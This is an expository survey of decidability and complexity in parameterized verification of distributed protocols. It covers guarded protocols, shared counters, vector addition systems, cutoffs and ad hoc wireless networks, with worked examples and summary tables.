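In some protocols, an agent can make certain moves only if the local states of the other agents meet a condition, called a guard. A "some" guard requires at least one other agent to be in a given set of states, and an "all" guard requires this of every other agent. The rule that a vehicle may enter an intersection only when it is empty is an "all" guard, since every other vehicle must be away or waiting. *Tight Cutoffs for Guarded Protocols with Fairness* (2015) notes that "all" guards can also model read-write locks, while "some" guards can model pairwise meetings for certain kinds of specification.

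Verification remains decidable for important classes of systems that use only one of the two kinds of guard. Emerson and Namjoshi pointed out in *Automatic Verification of Parameterized Synchronous Systems* (1996) that agents that move one at a time can use both kinds together to simulate a two-counter machine without guessing. The guard "all other agents are outside One" tests whether counter 1 is zero, and the guard "some other agent is in One" tests whether it is not zero.

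The controller must also be able to add exactly one. It can do this in four steps:

1. The controller enters a state called Add.
2. An idle agent may move to a state called Chosen if some other agent is in Add and all other agents are outside Chosen. Because agents move one at a time, the first agent to do so closes the way for the rest.
3. Once some agent is in Chosen, the controller moves to Confirm. The chosen agent may then move to One.
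4. The controller goes on to the next instruction once all other agents are outside Chosen.

Subtraction works the same way in reverse. The agents do not need a controller at the start, because one of them can become the controller under the guard "all other agents are still in the initial state". The guard is then false for all the others.

Since every zero test is correct, the controller can reach its halt state in some crowd if and only if P halts. Safety is therefore undecidable, even though the agents start alike and have no identities or neighbours. Esparza's conclusion that crowds need identities for full computing power does not extend to agents with both kinds of guard.

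Rules of this sort are natural in traffic. A driver may check that the intersection is empty before entering, and may also respond to the presence of a particular kind of vehicle, such as an ambulance. A general method for verifying designs built from such rules would also have to handle those that simulate two-counter machines.

### Shared counters

Agents can also communicate through shared counters. In the crowds Roupin studied, every counter starts at zero, and agents can add one to it, subtract one from it or test whether it is zero. Programmers use a similar device, the semaphore, to make threads wait for one another.

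Here the difficulty comes instead from the counters, which are unbounded even when the number of agents is fixed. A single agent with two counters is a two-counter machine. Undecidability for crowds does not immediately follow, because other agents can interfere with the computation. Consider a program that adds one to a counter, subtracts one, subtracts one again and then halts. A single agent gets stuck at the second subtraction. With two agents, both can add one, and then one can subtract twice and halt.

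Roupin could not prevent this by singling out one agent, since all agents start alike and any of them can run the same instructions. In the proof, all participating agents instead carry out the same instructions together. For a program with m transitions, the proof uses m + 4 counters: two for the program's own counters, one for each transition, and two to help synchronise the agents.

In an opening phase, each agent adds one to every transition counter, so with n participants each of these counters reaches n. When an agent starts the simulation, it raises a synchronising counter. Agents can join only if they find this counter at zero, so those that have not yet passed this test are excluded. If an excluded agent has already raised a transition counter, that counter can no longer fall to zero, and the corresponding transition becomes unavailable.

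Before carrying out a transition, each participant subtracts one from that transition's counter and waits until the counter is zero. The counter reaches zero only when all n agents have chosen the transition. The agents then restore the counter, and each performs the transition's operation once. A value of v in the original program therefore becomes n × v in the crowd. With three agents, for example, the value 2 becomes 6. Zero stays zero, so tests for zero still give the right results.

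If the original program can reach its final state, all participants can reach it together, and if it cannot, none of them can. It is therefore undecidable whether one agent can reach a given state, and also whether all agents can reach it at the same time. The number of counters in the proof grows with the program, and Roupin does not know whether the result holds for a fixed number. Three counters would be enough for undecidability if one of them started at 1, because the first agent to subtract from it could become the controller and run the program alone on the other two.

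As with a single machine, both questions are decidable if agents have only one counter or cannot test for zero. Without zero tests, a higher value never blocks a move. If one agent can raise a counter, any number of extra agents can do the same and make it as high as necessary, so an algorithm can remove that counter and continue with the others. With a single counter, extra agents can help even when there are zero tests. If some agents can raise the counter and others can lower it, they can adjust it before each move of the agent trying to reach the final state.

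### Branching time

The properties discussed so far are linear-time properties, which can be checked on each run separately. A branching-time property can also depend on continuations that are possible from a configuration but that the run does not take. Its notation adds A, meaning "on every run from here", and E, meaning "on some run from here". For the four-way stop, let R mean "all vehicles are away". The formula AG EF R means that from every configuration the system can reach, some continuation leads back to R. The four-way stop violates this formula because no continuation leads out of the deadlock.

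Bloem and colleagues report that branching-time properties are undecidable even for pairwise meetings, where linear-time safety and liveness are decidable. In a crowd with one controller, for example, a branching-time property can supply the missing zero test. The controller adds and subtracts by meeting memory agents one at a time. When it guesses that counter 1 is zero, it enters state Z. From Z, it can either continue with the program or meet an agent in state One and enter state Caught. That meeting is possible only if the counter is not zero.

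Let Z also stand for "the controller is in Z", K for "the controller is in Caught" and H for "the controller has halted". X means "at the next step", and U means "until". The formula is

E [ (Z → ¬EX K) U H ]

The formula is true exactly if some run leads to H and, at every Z along the way, no possible next step leads to K. All zero guesses on such a run are correct. The formula is therefore true for some number of agents exactly if P halts, and its negation is true for every number of agents exactly if P never halts. A linear-time formula can express that the controller did not enter Caught, but not that it had no opportunity to.

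Verifying branching-time properties can be undecidable even if processes never communicate. Mayr describes a result by Esparza and Kiehn on such processes, which can still create other processes. For every counter machine, one can construct a system of these processes and a branching-time formula that is true of the system exactly if the machine does not halt. The formula checks which actions are possible at each step, and so enforces the rules that the processes cannot enforce among themselves.

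### Where the zero test is not enough

Meetings and "some" guards can show that an agent is in a given state, whereas a zero test must show that none is. *Model Checking Guarded Protocols* (Emerson and Kahlon, 2003) maps which combinations of guards, meetings and broadcast are decidable, and the difference between detecting presence and detecting absence explains much of the pattern. "Some" guards can be added to pairwise meetings without losing decidability, as Bloem and colleagues note, but adding broadcast to guards usually makes verification undecidable.

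However, verification can be decidable even when a system has a zero test. Emerson and Namjoshi proved this for one controller and any number of identical agents that use both kinds of guard but all move at the same time. An extra agent can then copy another agent's moves at every step, so no rule can ensure that exactly one agent moves from Idle to One. When agents move one at a time, the first agent's move can make the guard false before a second agent follows. The simulation therefore requires changing a counter by exactly one as well as testing it for zero.

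Whether verification is decidable can also depend on whether the system has a controller. In a symmetric broadcast, all agents take part in the same step and none acts as the sender, as when a shared clock ticks. *Parameterized Model-Checking of Discrete-Timed Networks and Symmetric-Broadcast Systems* (2023) proves that liveness is decidable for agents that combine pairwise meetings with symmetric broadcasts and have no controller. With a controller, such systems can simulate ordinary broadcast, and liveness becomes undecidable. Undecidability does not always require a controller, since Roupin's agents with shared counters can compute correctly by acting together.

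Some undecidability proofs do not use a zero test. Ebnenasir and Klinkhamer's tiling proof for one-way rings, for example, has no counters or controller. Removing every zero test from a design language therefore does not guarantee that its verification problem is decidable, especially if the agents still have neighbours.

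## When can all sizes be checked, and at what cost?

Most of the undecidability proofs rely on agents that can both change a count by exactly one and check that it is zero. If agents lack either ability, an algorithm can often verify a design for every number of agents at once. The algorithm may still need more time or memory than any computer has.

### Counting agents instead of naming them

Counting abstraction represents a group of interchangeable agents by the number of agents in each local state. If 20 agents each have 10 possible local states, tracking them individually gives 10²⁰ configurations, while counting them gives only C(29, 9) = 10,015,005.

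Counting the agents in each state also turns a meeting between two agents into vector addition. Suppose one charging station is either free or busy, and each robot in a fleet is either driving or charging. A configuration is a list of four counts (free, busy, driving, charging), so a fleet of five robots, all driving, starts at (1, 0, 5, 0). When a robot docks, the station becomes busy and the robot starts charging, which adds (−1, +1, −1, +1) and gives (0, 1, 4, 1). When the robot leaves, adding (+1, −1, +1, −1) restores the old counts. No count may fall below zero, so a second robot cannot dock while the station is busy.

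A machine that works like this is a vector addition system, which is equivalent to a Petri net. Its state is a list of non-negative counters, and each step adds a fixed vector to it. The machine cannot test whether a counter is zero, because a higher count never prevents a step.

If the fleet size is unknown, there are infinitely many starting configurations. Esparza describes a method by Karp and Miller that handles them together by writing ω for "arbitrarily many", with ω + 1 = ω − 1 = ω. The search starts from (1, 0, ω, 0). Docking leads to (0, 1, ω, 1), and leaving leads back to the start. These two generalised configurations cover every run of every fleet, and neither has more than one robot charging. The search therefore proves the safety property for all fleet sizes after two steps.

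Now suppose that a fault leaves the station free after a robot docks. Docking adds (0, 0, −1, +1) and leads from (1, 0, ω, 0) to (1, 0, ω, 1). The new configuration is at least as large as the old one in every position, so further robots can dock in the same way. The method jumps to the limit (1, 0, ω, ω), in which any number of robots may be charging at once. These jumps guarantee that the search ends.

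### What a controller costs

*Reasoning about Systems with Many Processes* (German and Sistla, 1992) used vector addition systems to give the first fully automatic methods for verifying certain temporal properties for any number of communicating processes. Its main model has one controller and any number of identical users, which communicate in pairs. To check a linear-time property of one process, the algorithm builds an automaton that accepts exactly the runs violating the property, combines it with the vector addition system, and looks for an infinite run that the automaton accepts. The running time is doubly exponential in the size of the controller and user templates and the property.

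Checking safety alone can also take a great deal of memory. Roupin reports that deciding whether a vector addition system can reach a given control state is EXPSPACE-complete, so memory exponential in the size of the design is enough, and some designs require it. Esparza traces both halves of this result to the 1970s. Rackoff proved that if an unsafe state is reachable, some run of at most doubly exponential length reaches it. Each step involves at most two agents, so this also limits how many agents an error can require. Lipton proved that a Petri net of size n² can simulate a counter that goes up to 2 to the power 2ⁿ. For n = 6 the counter goes up to about 18 billion billion, and raising n by one squares that number. A computable cutoff therefore exists for pairwise meetings, unlike for rings whose token carries a value, but it can be far too large to use.

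Without a controller, checking takes much less time. For identical agents, German and Sistla found an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the template but exponential in the length of the formula. A safety check only needs to collect the local states that agents can reach. Suppose two idle agents can meet and become a leader and a follower, and two leaders can meet and collide. The algorithm starts with the set {Idle}. The first kind of meeting adds Leader and Follower, and the second adds Collision. Four agents can produce this error by forming two pairs, whose leaders then collide.

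The algorithm does not need to count agents, because any number of them can repeat a move that one agent has made. The set of local states it has found can only grow, so the search ends after at most as many rounds as there are local states. This reasoning fails when the system has a controller, because there is only one and it may be able to make a given move only once.

Roupin's crowds with shared counters show the same effect. If the counters can't be tested for zero, deciding whether a given state can be reached is EXPSPACE-complete for a single process but takes only polynomial time for a crowd, even though a crowd seems more complicated. The high complexity returns if one counter starts at 1, because the crowd can then produce a controller.

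### Fairness, deadlock and exact counts

Liveness usually depends on a fairness assumption, for example that an agent able to move infinitely often does so. German and Sistla proved that checking a property on fair runs is still decidable for systems with a controller, but at least as hard as exact reachability. Exact reachability is the problem of deciding whether a vector addition system can reach a configuration with exactly the given counts, whereas coverability requires only at least those counts. Detecting a possible deadlock is just as hard, since a deadlock requires certain local states to be empty.

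Exact reachability amounts to a single zero test at the end of a run. This is enough to make the problem Ackermann-complete, as Roupin reports. It is not enough to simulate a two-counter machine, which needs zero tests throughout. The name refers to Ackermann's function, which grows extremely fast. One version uses a series of functions, the first of which doubles n. The second starts from 1 and doubles n times, which gives 2ⁿ. The third starts from 1 and applies the second n times, which gives a tower of n twos, each the exponent of the one before. Each later function applies the previous one in the same way. Ackermann's function at n is the value of the nth function at n, so its first four values are 2, 4, 16 and a tower of 65,536 twos.

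German and Sistla also considered a logic with quantifiers over processes, which can relate the behaviour of several processes. Verification in this logic is undecidable when the system has a controller. Their positive results cover properties of a single process and certain global properties, such as mutual exclusion, which they verify by checking one process in a modified system.

### Searching backwards from the error

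The number of agents that change state in a broadcast depends on how many are listening, so a broadcast cannot be represented as adding a fixed vector. But extra agents cannot prevent a broadcast, and this is enough for a different method to work.

Configurations can be ordered by writing c ≤ d if d has at least as many agents as c in every local state. A system is well-structured if its ordering meets two conditions, which Eichler, Jacobs and Weil-Kennedy (2024), in *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Precise (0,1)-Counter Abstraction*, set out:

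- Every infinite sequence of configurations contains an earlier one that is ≤ a later one. A reflexive and transitive ordering with this property is a well-quasi-order.
- If c can move to c′ in one step and c ≤ d, then d can move in one step to some d′ with c′ ≤ d′. Larger configurations can thus do whatever smaller ones can.

Suppose a fleet of drones chooses a coordinator by radio. Each drone is idle, a candidate or a leader, and all start idle. An idle drone may become a candidate at any time. A candidate may broadcast that it is taking over, which makes it a leader and returns all other candidates to idle. The designer has overlooked the case where an existing leader receives this message, so that drone remains a leader. The error is a configuration with two leaders.

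We can write a configuration as (idle, candidates, leaders). The error set contains every configuration with at least two leaders, so its one minimal configuration, (0, 0, 2), represents infinitely many. The algorithm repeatedly finds the configurations that can enter the set in one step and adds the minimal ones that are new.

| Round | New minimal configurations | Step towards the error |
|---|---|---|
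| 0 | (0, 0, 2) | The error itself |
| 1 | (0, 1, 1) | The candidate broadcasts and becomes a second leader |
| 2 | (1, 0, 1) | The idle drone becomes a candidate |
| 3 | (1, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 0) | A candidate broadcasts, leaving one leader and one idle drone |
| 4 | (2, 0, 0) | An idle drone becomes a candidate |
| 5 | None | The search ends |

A fleet of n drones starts in configuration (n, 0, 0). For every fleet of two or more drones, this is at least (2, 0, 0), so the design is unsafe. Reading the table upwards gives a counterexample in which one drone takes over and then the other does.

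The designer can correct the mistake by having a leader become idle when it hears the broadcast. Every broadcast then leaves exactly one leader, and becoming a candidate does not change the number of leaders, so neither step can take the system into the error set from outside it. The search therefore ends in the first round with (0, 0, 2) as its only minimal configuration. No starting configuration is at least (0, 0, 2), so the corrected design is safe for every number of drones.

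The search always terminates. If it did not, each round would add a configuration, and these would form an infinite sequence in which no earlier configuration is ≤ a later one, which is impossible in a well-quasi-order.

This argument does not bound how long the search will take. With two local states, a sequence can start at (2, 0), continue with (1, 100), (1, 99) and so on down to (1, 0), then jump to (0, 10,000) and count down again. No pair in this sequence is at least as large as an earlier one in both components. Each additional local state allows longer sequences of this kind. Esparza cites a proof by Schmitz and Schnoebelen that the time needed to decide safety for broadcast grows faster than any primitive recursive function, a class that includes towers of exponentials of any fixed height. Safety for broadcast is Ackermann-complete. For pairwise meetings, the same backward search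 takes only doubly exponential time.

Backward search does not work in general for "all" guards, because an extra agent can block a move under such a guard. For example, a vehicle that could enter an empty intersection has to wait if another vehicle is already there. Backward search also does not extend to liveness for broadcast, which is undecidable.

Backward search also works for some algorithms in which agents vote. *Parameterized Verification of Round-based Distributed Algorithms via Extended Threshold Automata* (Baumeister, Eichler and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that act once enough messages have arrived, for example from n − t of n agents when up to t may be faulty. In the standard model the message counts never fall, and backward search decides coverability. Algorithms that work in rounds reset their counts, which makes the problem undecidable in general, so the search may run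 forever. Baumeister and colleagues remark that a guarantee of termination is no use to an engineer if the run could take a thousand years. Their search did finish on a consensus algorithm called phase king and on the protocol of the Red Belly Blockchain, neither of which had been verified fully automatically before.

### When occupied or empty is enough

For some means of communication, verification doesn't require counting the agents in each local state. Eichler and colleagues record only whether each local state is occupied or empty. With 10 local states, this leaves at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations for each state of the controller, and these cover any number of agents.

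The simplification is exact if agents can copy one another, meaning that when one agent moves from a state p to a state q, any others in p can follow it. Agents can do this with broadcasts that any agent may miss, with "some" guards, and with a shared variable without a lock. They can't do it with pairwise meetings or reliable broadcasts, which can move exactly one agent. Both kinds of guard are allowed together if all agents take part in every step, but combining them leads to undecidability when agents move one at a time.

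Eichler and colleagues proved that reachability problems for this class are PSPACE-complete, so they can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the design. For broadcasts that agents may miss and for "some" guards, checking whether an agent can reach a bad state takes only polynomial time if there is no controller. The problem becomes NP-complete if certain states must also be empty.

The simplification can fail for infinite runs. Suppose each broadcast moves at least one agent from a first state to a second, and no agent ever returns. With finitely many agents, the broadcast can happen at most once per agent. But a model that records only that both states are occupied contains a loop that repeats the broadcast forever. For "some" guards, Eichler and colleagues showed that the model gives the right answer for infinite runs too.

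Copying also explains why systems that share a variable without a lock are relatively easy to check. *Parameterized Verification of Asynchronous Shared-Memory Systems*, by Esparza, Ganty and Majumdar, studies systems in which a leader and any number of contributors read and write a variable that can hold finitely many values. Any contributor can have a copycat that repeats each of its reads and writes immediately after it. So once a contributor has written a value, a copycat can be ready to write it again at any later time. Simulating one contributor per value is therefore enough to reproduce everything the leader could observe with any number of contributors. Checking safety is coNP-complete, so every unsafe design has short evidence of its error that can be checked quickly.

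### Cutoffs

A cutoff reduces verification for all sizes to ordinary model checking up to a fixed size. For one-way rings in which agents pass a plain token, Bloem and colleagues report cutoffs from 2 to 5 agents. The cutoff depends on the property being checked but not on the agents' template.

Cutoffs can be this small because agents that the property does not mention can do little except hold the token for a while and pass it on. For the agents it does mention, ten others in a row differ from one only in how long the token takes to come back, and formulas without a "next step" operator cannot express that difference. A property of a single agent therefore needs one more agent to stand for the rest of the ring, which gives a cutoff of 2. A property of two agents anywhere in the ring needs one more agent for each of the two gaps between them, which gives a cutoff of 4.

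For example, Milner's scheduler starts tasks in turn around a ring and must not restart a task before the task has finished. A plain token is enough to coordinate the scheduler, so checking a few agents establishes such properties for rings of any size.

For agents with "some" guards, Emerson and Kahlon found a cutoff of |Q| + 2, where |Q| is the number of local states in the template. *Tight Cutoffs for Guarded Protocols with Fairness* explains the proof, which turns any violation in a large crowd into one in a small crowd. The small crowd contains a copy of the agent whose behaviour violates the property. It also contains, for each local state that appears in the large crowd, an agent that reaches that state as early as any agent did in the original run and then stays there. Every "some" guard that was true in the large crowd is then true in the small one. One more agent may be needed to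 keep the run going forever, which brings the total to 1 + |Q| + 1.

Conversely, adding agents to a small system never removes a violation, because a new agent can stay in its initial state without making any "some" guard false.

The agents that stay put violate fairness, because they never move again. The proof for fair runs therefore uses two agents for some of the states and has them take turns, so that one stays in the state while the other moves. This raises the cutoff to 2|Q| for a property of one agent.

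For "all" guards, Emerson and Kahlon obtained a cutoff of 2|Q| + 1 under two restrictions. Every agent must be able to stay in its initial state indefinitely, and an agent in that state must never make a guard false. The intersection rule from earlier meets both if "away" is the initial state. Removing an agent can never make an "all" guard false, so we can delete most agents from a run. However, deleting an agent from a deadlock might free another, so preserving the deadlock can require keeping up to two agents per local state. The second agent can matter because an agent's guard refers only to the others.

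These numbers can still be too large for model checking. In *Analyzing Guarded Protocols*, Jacobs and Sakr (2017) observed that cutoffs should depend on how agents communicate rather than on how many states they have. For "some" guards, they replaced the number of local states in the cutoff formula with the number of different guards. A template with 50 local states and three guards then has a cutoff of 5 instead of 52 for a property of one agent. This reduces the number of combinations of local states from more than 10⁸⁸ to 312.5 million.

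Jacobs and Sakr applied their results to a protocol for shared data. An agent may start reading if no other agent is writing, and may start writing if no other agent is reading or writing. Their cutoff for detecting an agent that is stuck forever under fair scheduling is 5. The check showed that an agent waiting to write can wait forever if the others take turns reading so that at least one is always reading. The repair prevents agents from asking to read while another agent is waiting to write, and raises the cutoff to 7.

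The method depends on the details of the guards. Jacobs and Sakr also constructed a template in which an agent can get stuck among nine agents but not among eight. Slightly larger versions need 13 and 19 agents before one can get stuck. For "all" guards in general, a cutoff for this kind of error must grow at least quadratically with the number of local states.

### More structure and more memory

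Researchers have recently looked for decidable classes in which agents have neighbours or more than a finite memory. Delpy, Muscholl and Sutre (2026), in *On Parameterized Verification Over Tree Topologies*, arranged agents in a tree, where each can meet only its parent and its children. They showed that for trees of depth one, which consist of a controller with a crowd, the safety problem is equivalent to coverability in a vector addition system. In deeper trees, a branch can store a counter and mark its end, which allows a zero test. Safety is therefore undecidable if the depth is unlimited.

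Delpy and colleagues restored decidability by limiting the number of phases, where a phase is a period in which an agent meets only its parent or only its children. For any fixed number of phases, checking safety is EXPSPACE-complete, however deep the tree is. One of their examples is a program that scans web pages and starts a child process for each link. Each process receives an address from its parent, exchanges addresses with its children and reports back to its parent, which takes three phases. Limiting only the depth is much less effective, because the complexity then rises through a hierarchy of functions that extends beyond Ackermann's.

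The results are less favourable when agents broadcast to their neighbours. In this setting, a phase is a period in which an agent only sends or only receives. According to *Phase-Bounded Broadcast Networks over Topologies of Communication* (2024), safety is decidable with up to two phases and undecidable with more than six. *The Complexity of Nested Reset Counter Systems* (2026) determines the exact complexity when the depth of the network is limited instead of the number of phases. It is in the same hierarchy as the complexity for trees.

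Small additions to an agent's memory can also affect decidability and running time. *Parameterized Reachability for Register Machines with Data* proves that reachability is decidable for agents with one register for data from an infinite domain, but the algorithm's running time is not primitive recursive. The paper also notes that reachability is decidable for agents with one clock each and undecidable for agents with two.

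### Results by type of communication

The table below covers finite-state agents. Every agent can interact with every other, except in the rings. Liveness refers to linear-time properties, without fairness unless the table mentions it. German and Sistla's method applies to the two rows on shared variables because a controller can simulate the variable, which turns each read or write into a meeting.

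| Communication | Safety | Liveness |
|---|---|---|
| One-way ring, token with values | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| One-way ring, plain token | Decidable, cutoffs of 2 to 5 | Decidable, cutoffs of 2 to 5 |
| Broadcast | Ackermann-complete | Undecidable |
| Message to at most one agent, sender never waits | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Broadcast that agents may miss | Polynomial time without a controller, at most polynomial memory with one | Decidable whether a state can recur forever |
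| Pairwise meetings with a controller | EXPSPACE-complete | Doubly exponential time; with fairness, at least as hard as exact reachability |
| Pairwise meetings without a controller | Polynomial time | Polynomial in the template, exponential in the formula |
| Shared variable with a lock | EXPSPACE-complete | Decidable |
| Shared variable without a lock | coNP-complete with a controller, polynomial time without | Decidable |
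| "Some" guards | Cutoff: local states + 2 | Cutoff: local states + 2; with fairness, 2 × local states |
| "All" guards, restricted as above | Cutoff: 2 × local states + 1 | Cutoff: 2 × local states + 1 |
| Both kinds of guard, agents moving one at a time | Undecidable | Undecidable |

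## What happens when connections between agents vary or change?

Most of the results so far apply to networks whose shape is fixed in advance, such as a ring or a network where every agent can interact with every other. A designer of wireless devices often can't assume a fixed shape, because a radio message reaches only the devices in range. The designer doesn't know which devices those will be, and they may change while the system is running. Verification then has to cover every pattern of links as well as every number of agents.

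### Wireless networks of unknown shape

*Parameterized Verification of Ad Hoc Networks* (Delzanno, Sangnier and Zavattaro, 2010) studies wireless devices that communicate directly, without fixed infrastructure. Each agent is a finite-state process at a node of a graph, and its broadcasts reach exactly its neighbours. The agents have no identities and all run the same program, which may have several initial states. The graph can have any finite size and shape, but in the basic model it does not change during a run.

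Delzanno and colleagues asked three questions about such a program. Each asks whether there is some network with a certain kind of run:

- **COVER:** Can at least one agent reach a given state? If it is an error state, a yes means that the program is unsafe.
- **REPEAT-COVER:** Can a run pass infinitely often through configurations in which some agent is in the given state? This can show whether errors may keep recurring in a protocol that is meant to recover from them.
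- **TARGET:** Can all agents be in a given set of states at the same time? If agents can't leave these states, a yes means that the whole network can come to a halt.

All three questions are undecidable. This is less obvious than for rings, because a program can't rely on any structure if the network may have any shape. The proof solves this problem by having the agents create the structure they need.

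### How agents build their own counters

The agents do this by switching off unwanted neighbours. In the basic version, each agent starts as either a seeker or a responder, and an agent that has switched off never acts again.

1. A seeker broadcasts a request. Other seekers that receive it switch off.
2. A responder that receives the request broadcasts an acknowledgement, unless a second request arrives first, in which case it switches off. The acknowledgement switches off any other responder in range that has not yet sent one, and any seeker that has not yet sent a request.
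3. The seeker that sent the request receives the acknowledgement and broadcasts an OK. If a second acknowledgement arrives first, it switches off.
4. The responder receives the OK, which completes the pair.

Delzanno and colleagues proved that when a responder has reached the last step, exactly one of its neighbours is a successful seeker, and all other neighbours of the two agents are off. The pair is therefore isolated, whatever the surrounding network. The handshake fails in many networks, but this does not matter because the three questions are only about whether some network works.

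An extended version of the handshake builds two chains. A leader pairs up with one agent for each chain, each of these pairs up with another agent, and so on. Both neighbours of an agent in a chain receive its broadcasts, so the agents take on three roles that repeat along the chain to tell the neighbour before them from the one after. At some point an agent ends its chain and sends a message back to the leader. Once both chains are complete, no other agent can interfere with them.

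Each chain stores one counter of a two-counter machine. As in the rings, each agent holds at most one unit, but here the units always occupy the agents closest to the leader. Requests to add or subtract travel along the chain, and an acknowledgement travels back. The leader can test for zero by checking only the first agent in the chain, because the counter is zero exactly when that agent is empty.

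The possible networks include lines of every length, so the leader can reach its halt state in some network if and only if the simulated program halts. COVER is therefore undecidable.

This result also holds for the other two questions. For REPEAT-COVER, letting the leader take idle steps forever once it has halted is enough. For TARGET, the program also includes a kind of agent that ignores everything until the leader halts and then broadcasts an instruction to move to a final state. If one such agent is a neighbour of all the others, they can all be in the final state at the same time.

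### Which shapes make COVER decidable

The simulation needs chains of unlimited length, so an obvious remedy is to limit the length of simple paths, which are paths that visit no agent twice. Even if every simple path visits at most K agents, for some fixed K, the network can still have any number of agents. For example, a few connected servers can each have any number of clients that communicate only with their own server.

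Delzanno and colleagues showed that COVER is decidable under this restriction, using backward search on graphs instead of counts. One configuration is smaller than another if deleting agents and their links from the larger one produces it. The links between the remaining agents must match exactly, because an extra link could carry a message that switches an agent off. With bounded paths this ordering is a well-quasi-order, so the search always ends. Without the bound, rings of growing size are a counterexample, since deleting agents from a ring never leaves a smaller ring.

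*Parameterized Verification of Safety Properties in Ad Hoc Network Protocols* (2011) reports that COVER remains undecidable even in networks where any two agents are at most a fixed number of hops apart. In a wheel, for example, a hub is a neighbour of every agent on a ring, so no two agents are more than two hops apart. But the ring can be arbitrarily long, and the handshake can switch off the hub.

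Networks in which every agent is in range of every other also have long paths, but agents can't isolate a chain there because every agent receives every message. COVER is then the safety problem for ordinary broadcast, which is decidable. Delzanno, Sangnier and Zavattaro proved in *On the Power of Cliques in the Parameterized Verification of Ad Hoc Networks* (2011) that the problem is Ackermann-hard.

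REPEAT-COVER and TARGET remain undecidable even if no simple path visits more than three agents, as in a star with the leader in the centre and the memory agents around it. In a star, the leader can run the earlier simulation for broadcast, in which every wrong guess at a zero test permanently removes at least one memory agent. The agents cannot test reliably for zero when paths are bounded, but these two questions provide the missing test.

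### Why unreliable links make verification easier

Delzanno and colleagues then allowed agents to move. At any time, an agent may lose any of its links and gain any others, without sending a message or changing its local state. All three questions become decidable with this change, although one might expect it to make verification even harder.

Bloem and colleagues report the same for networks with fixed links where a broadcast may fail to reach some of the sender's neighbours. The two models are equivalent. A moving agent can miss a message by leaving the sender's range just before the broadcast and returning just after it. Conversely, if all agents are in range of one another, losing the right messages has the same effect as any pattern of links.

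The handshake is unreliable when agents can move. Suppose a seeker and a responder form a pair while a second seeker is out of range. The second seeker receives none of their messages, so it stays active and can move next to the responder after the pair is complete. In the same way, a leader can end up with two agents in the same position in a chain, and both may take a unit when the leader tries to add only one. The leader can't prevent this by sending more messages, because an agent that should switch off may miss those too.

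*The Cost of Parameterized Reachability in Mobile Ad Hoc Networks* (2012) shows that COVER takes only polynomial time when agents can move. An algorithm can start with the set of initial states and repeatedly add two kinds of state:

- states that an agent can enter by broadcasting, or by acting alone, from a state already in the set
- states that an agent can enter from a state in the set by receiving a message that another agent in the set can send.

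The algorithm never has to remove a state, because spare agents can stay out of range of any message that would disturb them. The same kind of search also checks safety in systems where agents meet in pairs and there is no controller.

For all three questions, Delzanno and colleagues translated the program into a Petri net that represents the number of agents in each local state but not the links between them. A broadcast in this net reaches an arbitrary selection of the agents able to receive it. COVER becomes coverability, and REPEAT-COVER becomes the question of whether a run can cover a configuration infinitely often. TARGET becomes exact reachability, because all states outside the given set must be empty. Exact reachability is Ackermann-complete in general, but the method of Eichler and colleagues also decides TARGET for these networks. It records only whether each state is occupied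 or empty.

| Network | COVER | REPEAT-COVER | TARGET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed links, any shape | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Fixed links, bounded distance between agents | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Fixed links, bounded simple paths | Decidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| All agents in range of one another | Decidable, Ackermann-hard | Undecidable | Undecidable |
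| Links that change arbitrarily, or messages that may be lost | Polynomial time | Decidable | Decidable |

The result for moving agents is useful even if the real network never changes. Agents in the model can move but don't have to, so every run of a fixed network is also a run of the mobile model. If no agent can reach an error state in the mobile model, the program is safe in every fixed network too. A polynomial-time check can therefore prove many programs safe, even though safety in fixed networks is undecidable.

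The check can also raise false alarms. Suppose a responder enters an error state if it receives another request after completing the handshake. In a fixed network this can't happen, because all its neighbours are off except its partner, which sends no more requests. In the mobile model, a second seeker can move into range and send one. A protocol that depends on stable links will therefore fail this check even if it is correct for the network it was designed for. The mobile model also lets agents disappear from one neighbourhood and immediately reappear in another, which a physical vehicle can't do.

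Giving the agents identifiers makes verification harder again. *Parameterized Broadcast Networks with Registers* (Guillou, Mascle and Waldburger, 2023) studies unreliable broadcast between agents with registers, which initially hold distinct values that can serve as identifiers. An agent can attach one of its values to a message, and a receiver can store that value or compare it with one of its own. This lets agents recognise each other even though broadcasts are unreliable. TARGET becomes undecidable. COVER remains decidable, but its running time is no longer primitive recursive unless each agent has only one register, in which case it is NP-complete.

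### Agents that join and leave

The models of Delzanno and colleagues don't allow agents to be created or deleted, whereas real devices may join a network or fail during operation. Adding creation and deletion makes no difference to COVER if agents are anonymous and can all interact with one another. A finite run creates only finitely many agents, so a large enough crowd can simulate it by starting with some agents in reserve, activating one whenever the run creates an agent, and moving an agent to a dead state whenever the run deletes one. Reserve and dead agents ignore all messages and don't affect any guards.

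Infinite runs differ from finite ones because a server that creates a new agent for every request can run forever, while a fixed reserve of agents may eventually run out. Repeated coverability can therefore have a different answer when agents can be created without limit, unless the system can reuse deleted agents.

Creation is also unnecessary in some cases where agents are arranged in a tree. Delpy and colleagues found that fixed trees of limited depth correspond closely to systems that can add and delete whole branches up to the same depth. These systems, called nested counter systems, have a decidable coverability problem.

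Verification is even harder if new agents can extend a chain without limit. If the last agent in a chain can create another agent and link to it, a leader with two such chains can simulate a two-counter machine without running out of memory. The simulation can start from a small network, so it is undecidable even whether one particular starting configuration leads to an error. In a parameterised family without creation, by contrast, model checking can always decide this for any single size.

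### Changes made by a program

As the agents' ability to extend a chain shows, a program that controls how links change can build and preserve the structure agents need for computing, whereas arbitrary changes destroy it. Such controlled reconfiguration is common in practice, for example when operators replace a faulty component or redirect traffic in a data centre. It can also go wrong. *On an Invariance Problem for Parameterized Concurrent Systems* (Bozga, Bueri and Iosif, 2022) refers to a cascading failure in Google's cloud that followed a reconfiguration.

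One of their examples is a ring of agents, each holding at most one token. An agent can pass its token to the next agent if that agent has none. As long as the ring contains at least one token and at least one agent without a token, some token can move, because somewhere an agent with a token comes just before one without. A reconfiguration program then removes the link between two neighbours, creates a new agent without a token, and links it to both of them.

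The proof has to show that the result is again a ring in which some token can move. This is difficult because other agents continue to pass tokens while the program is running. After the first step, for example, the ring has become a chain. The agents only move tokens along the chain, so the statement "the chain contains at least one token and one agent without a token" remains true. But "this agent has a token and the next one doesn't" can become false before the program takes its next step.

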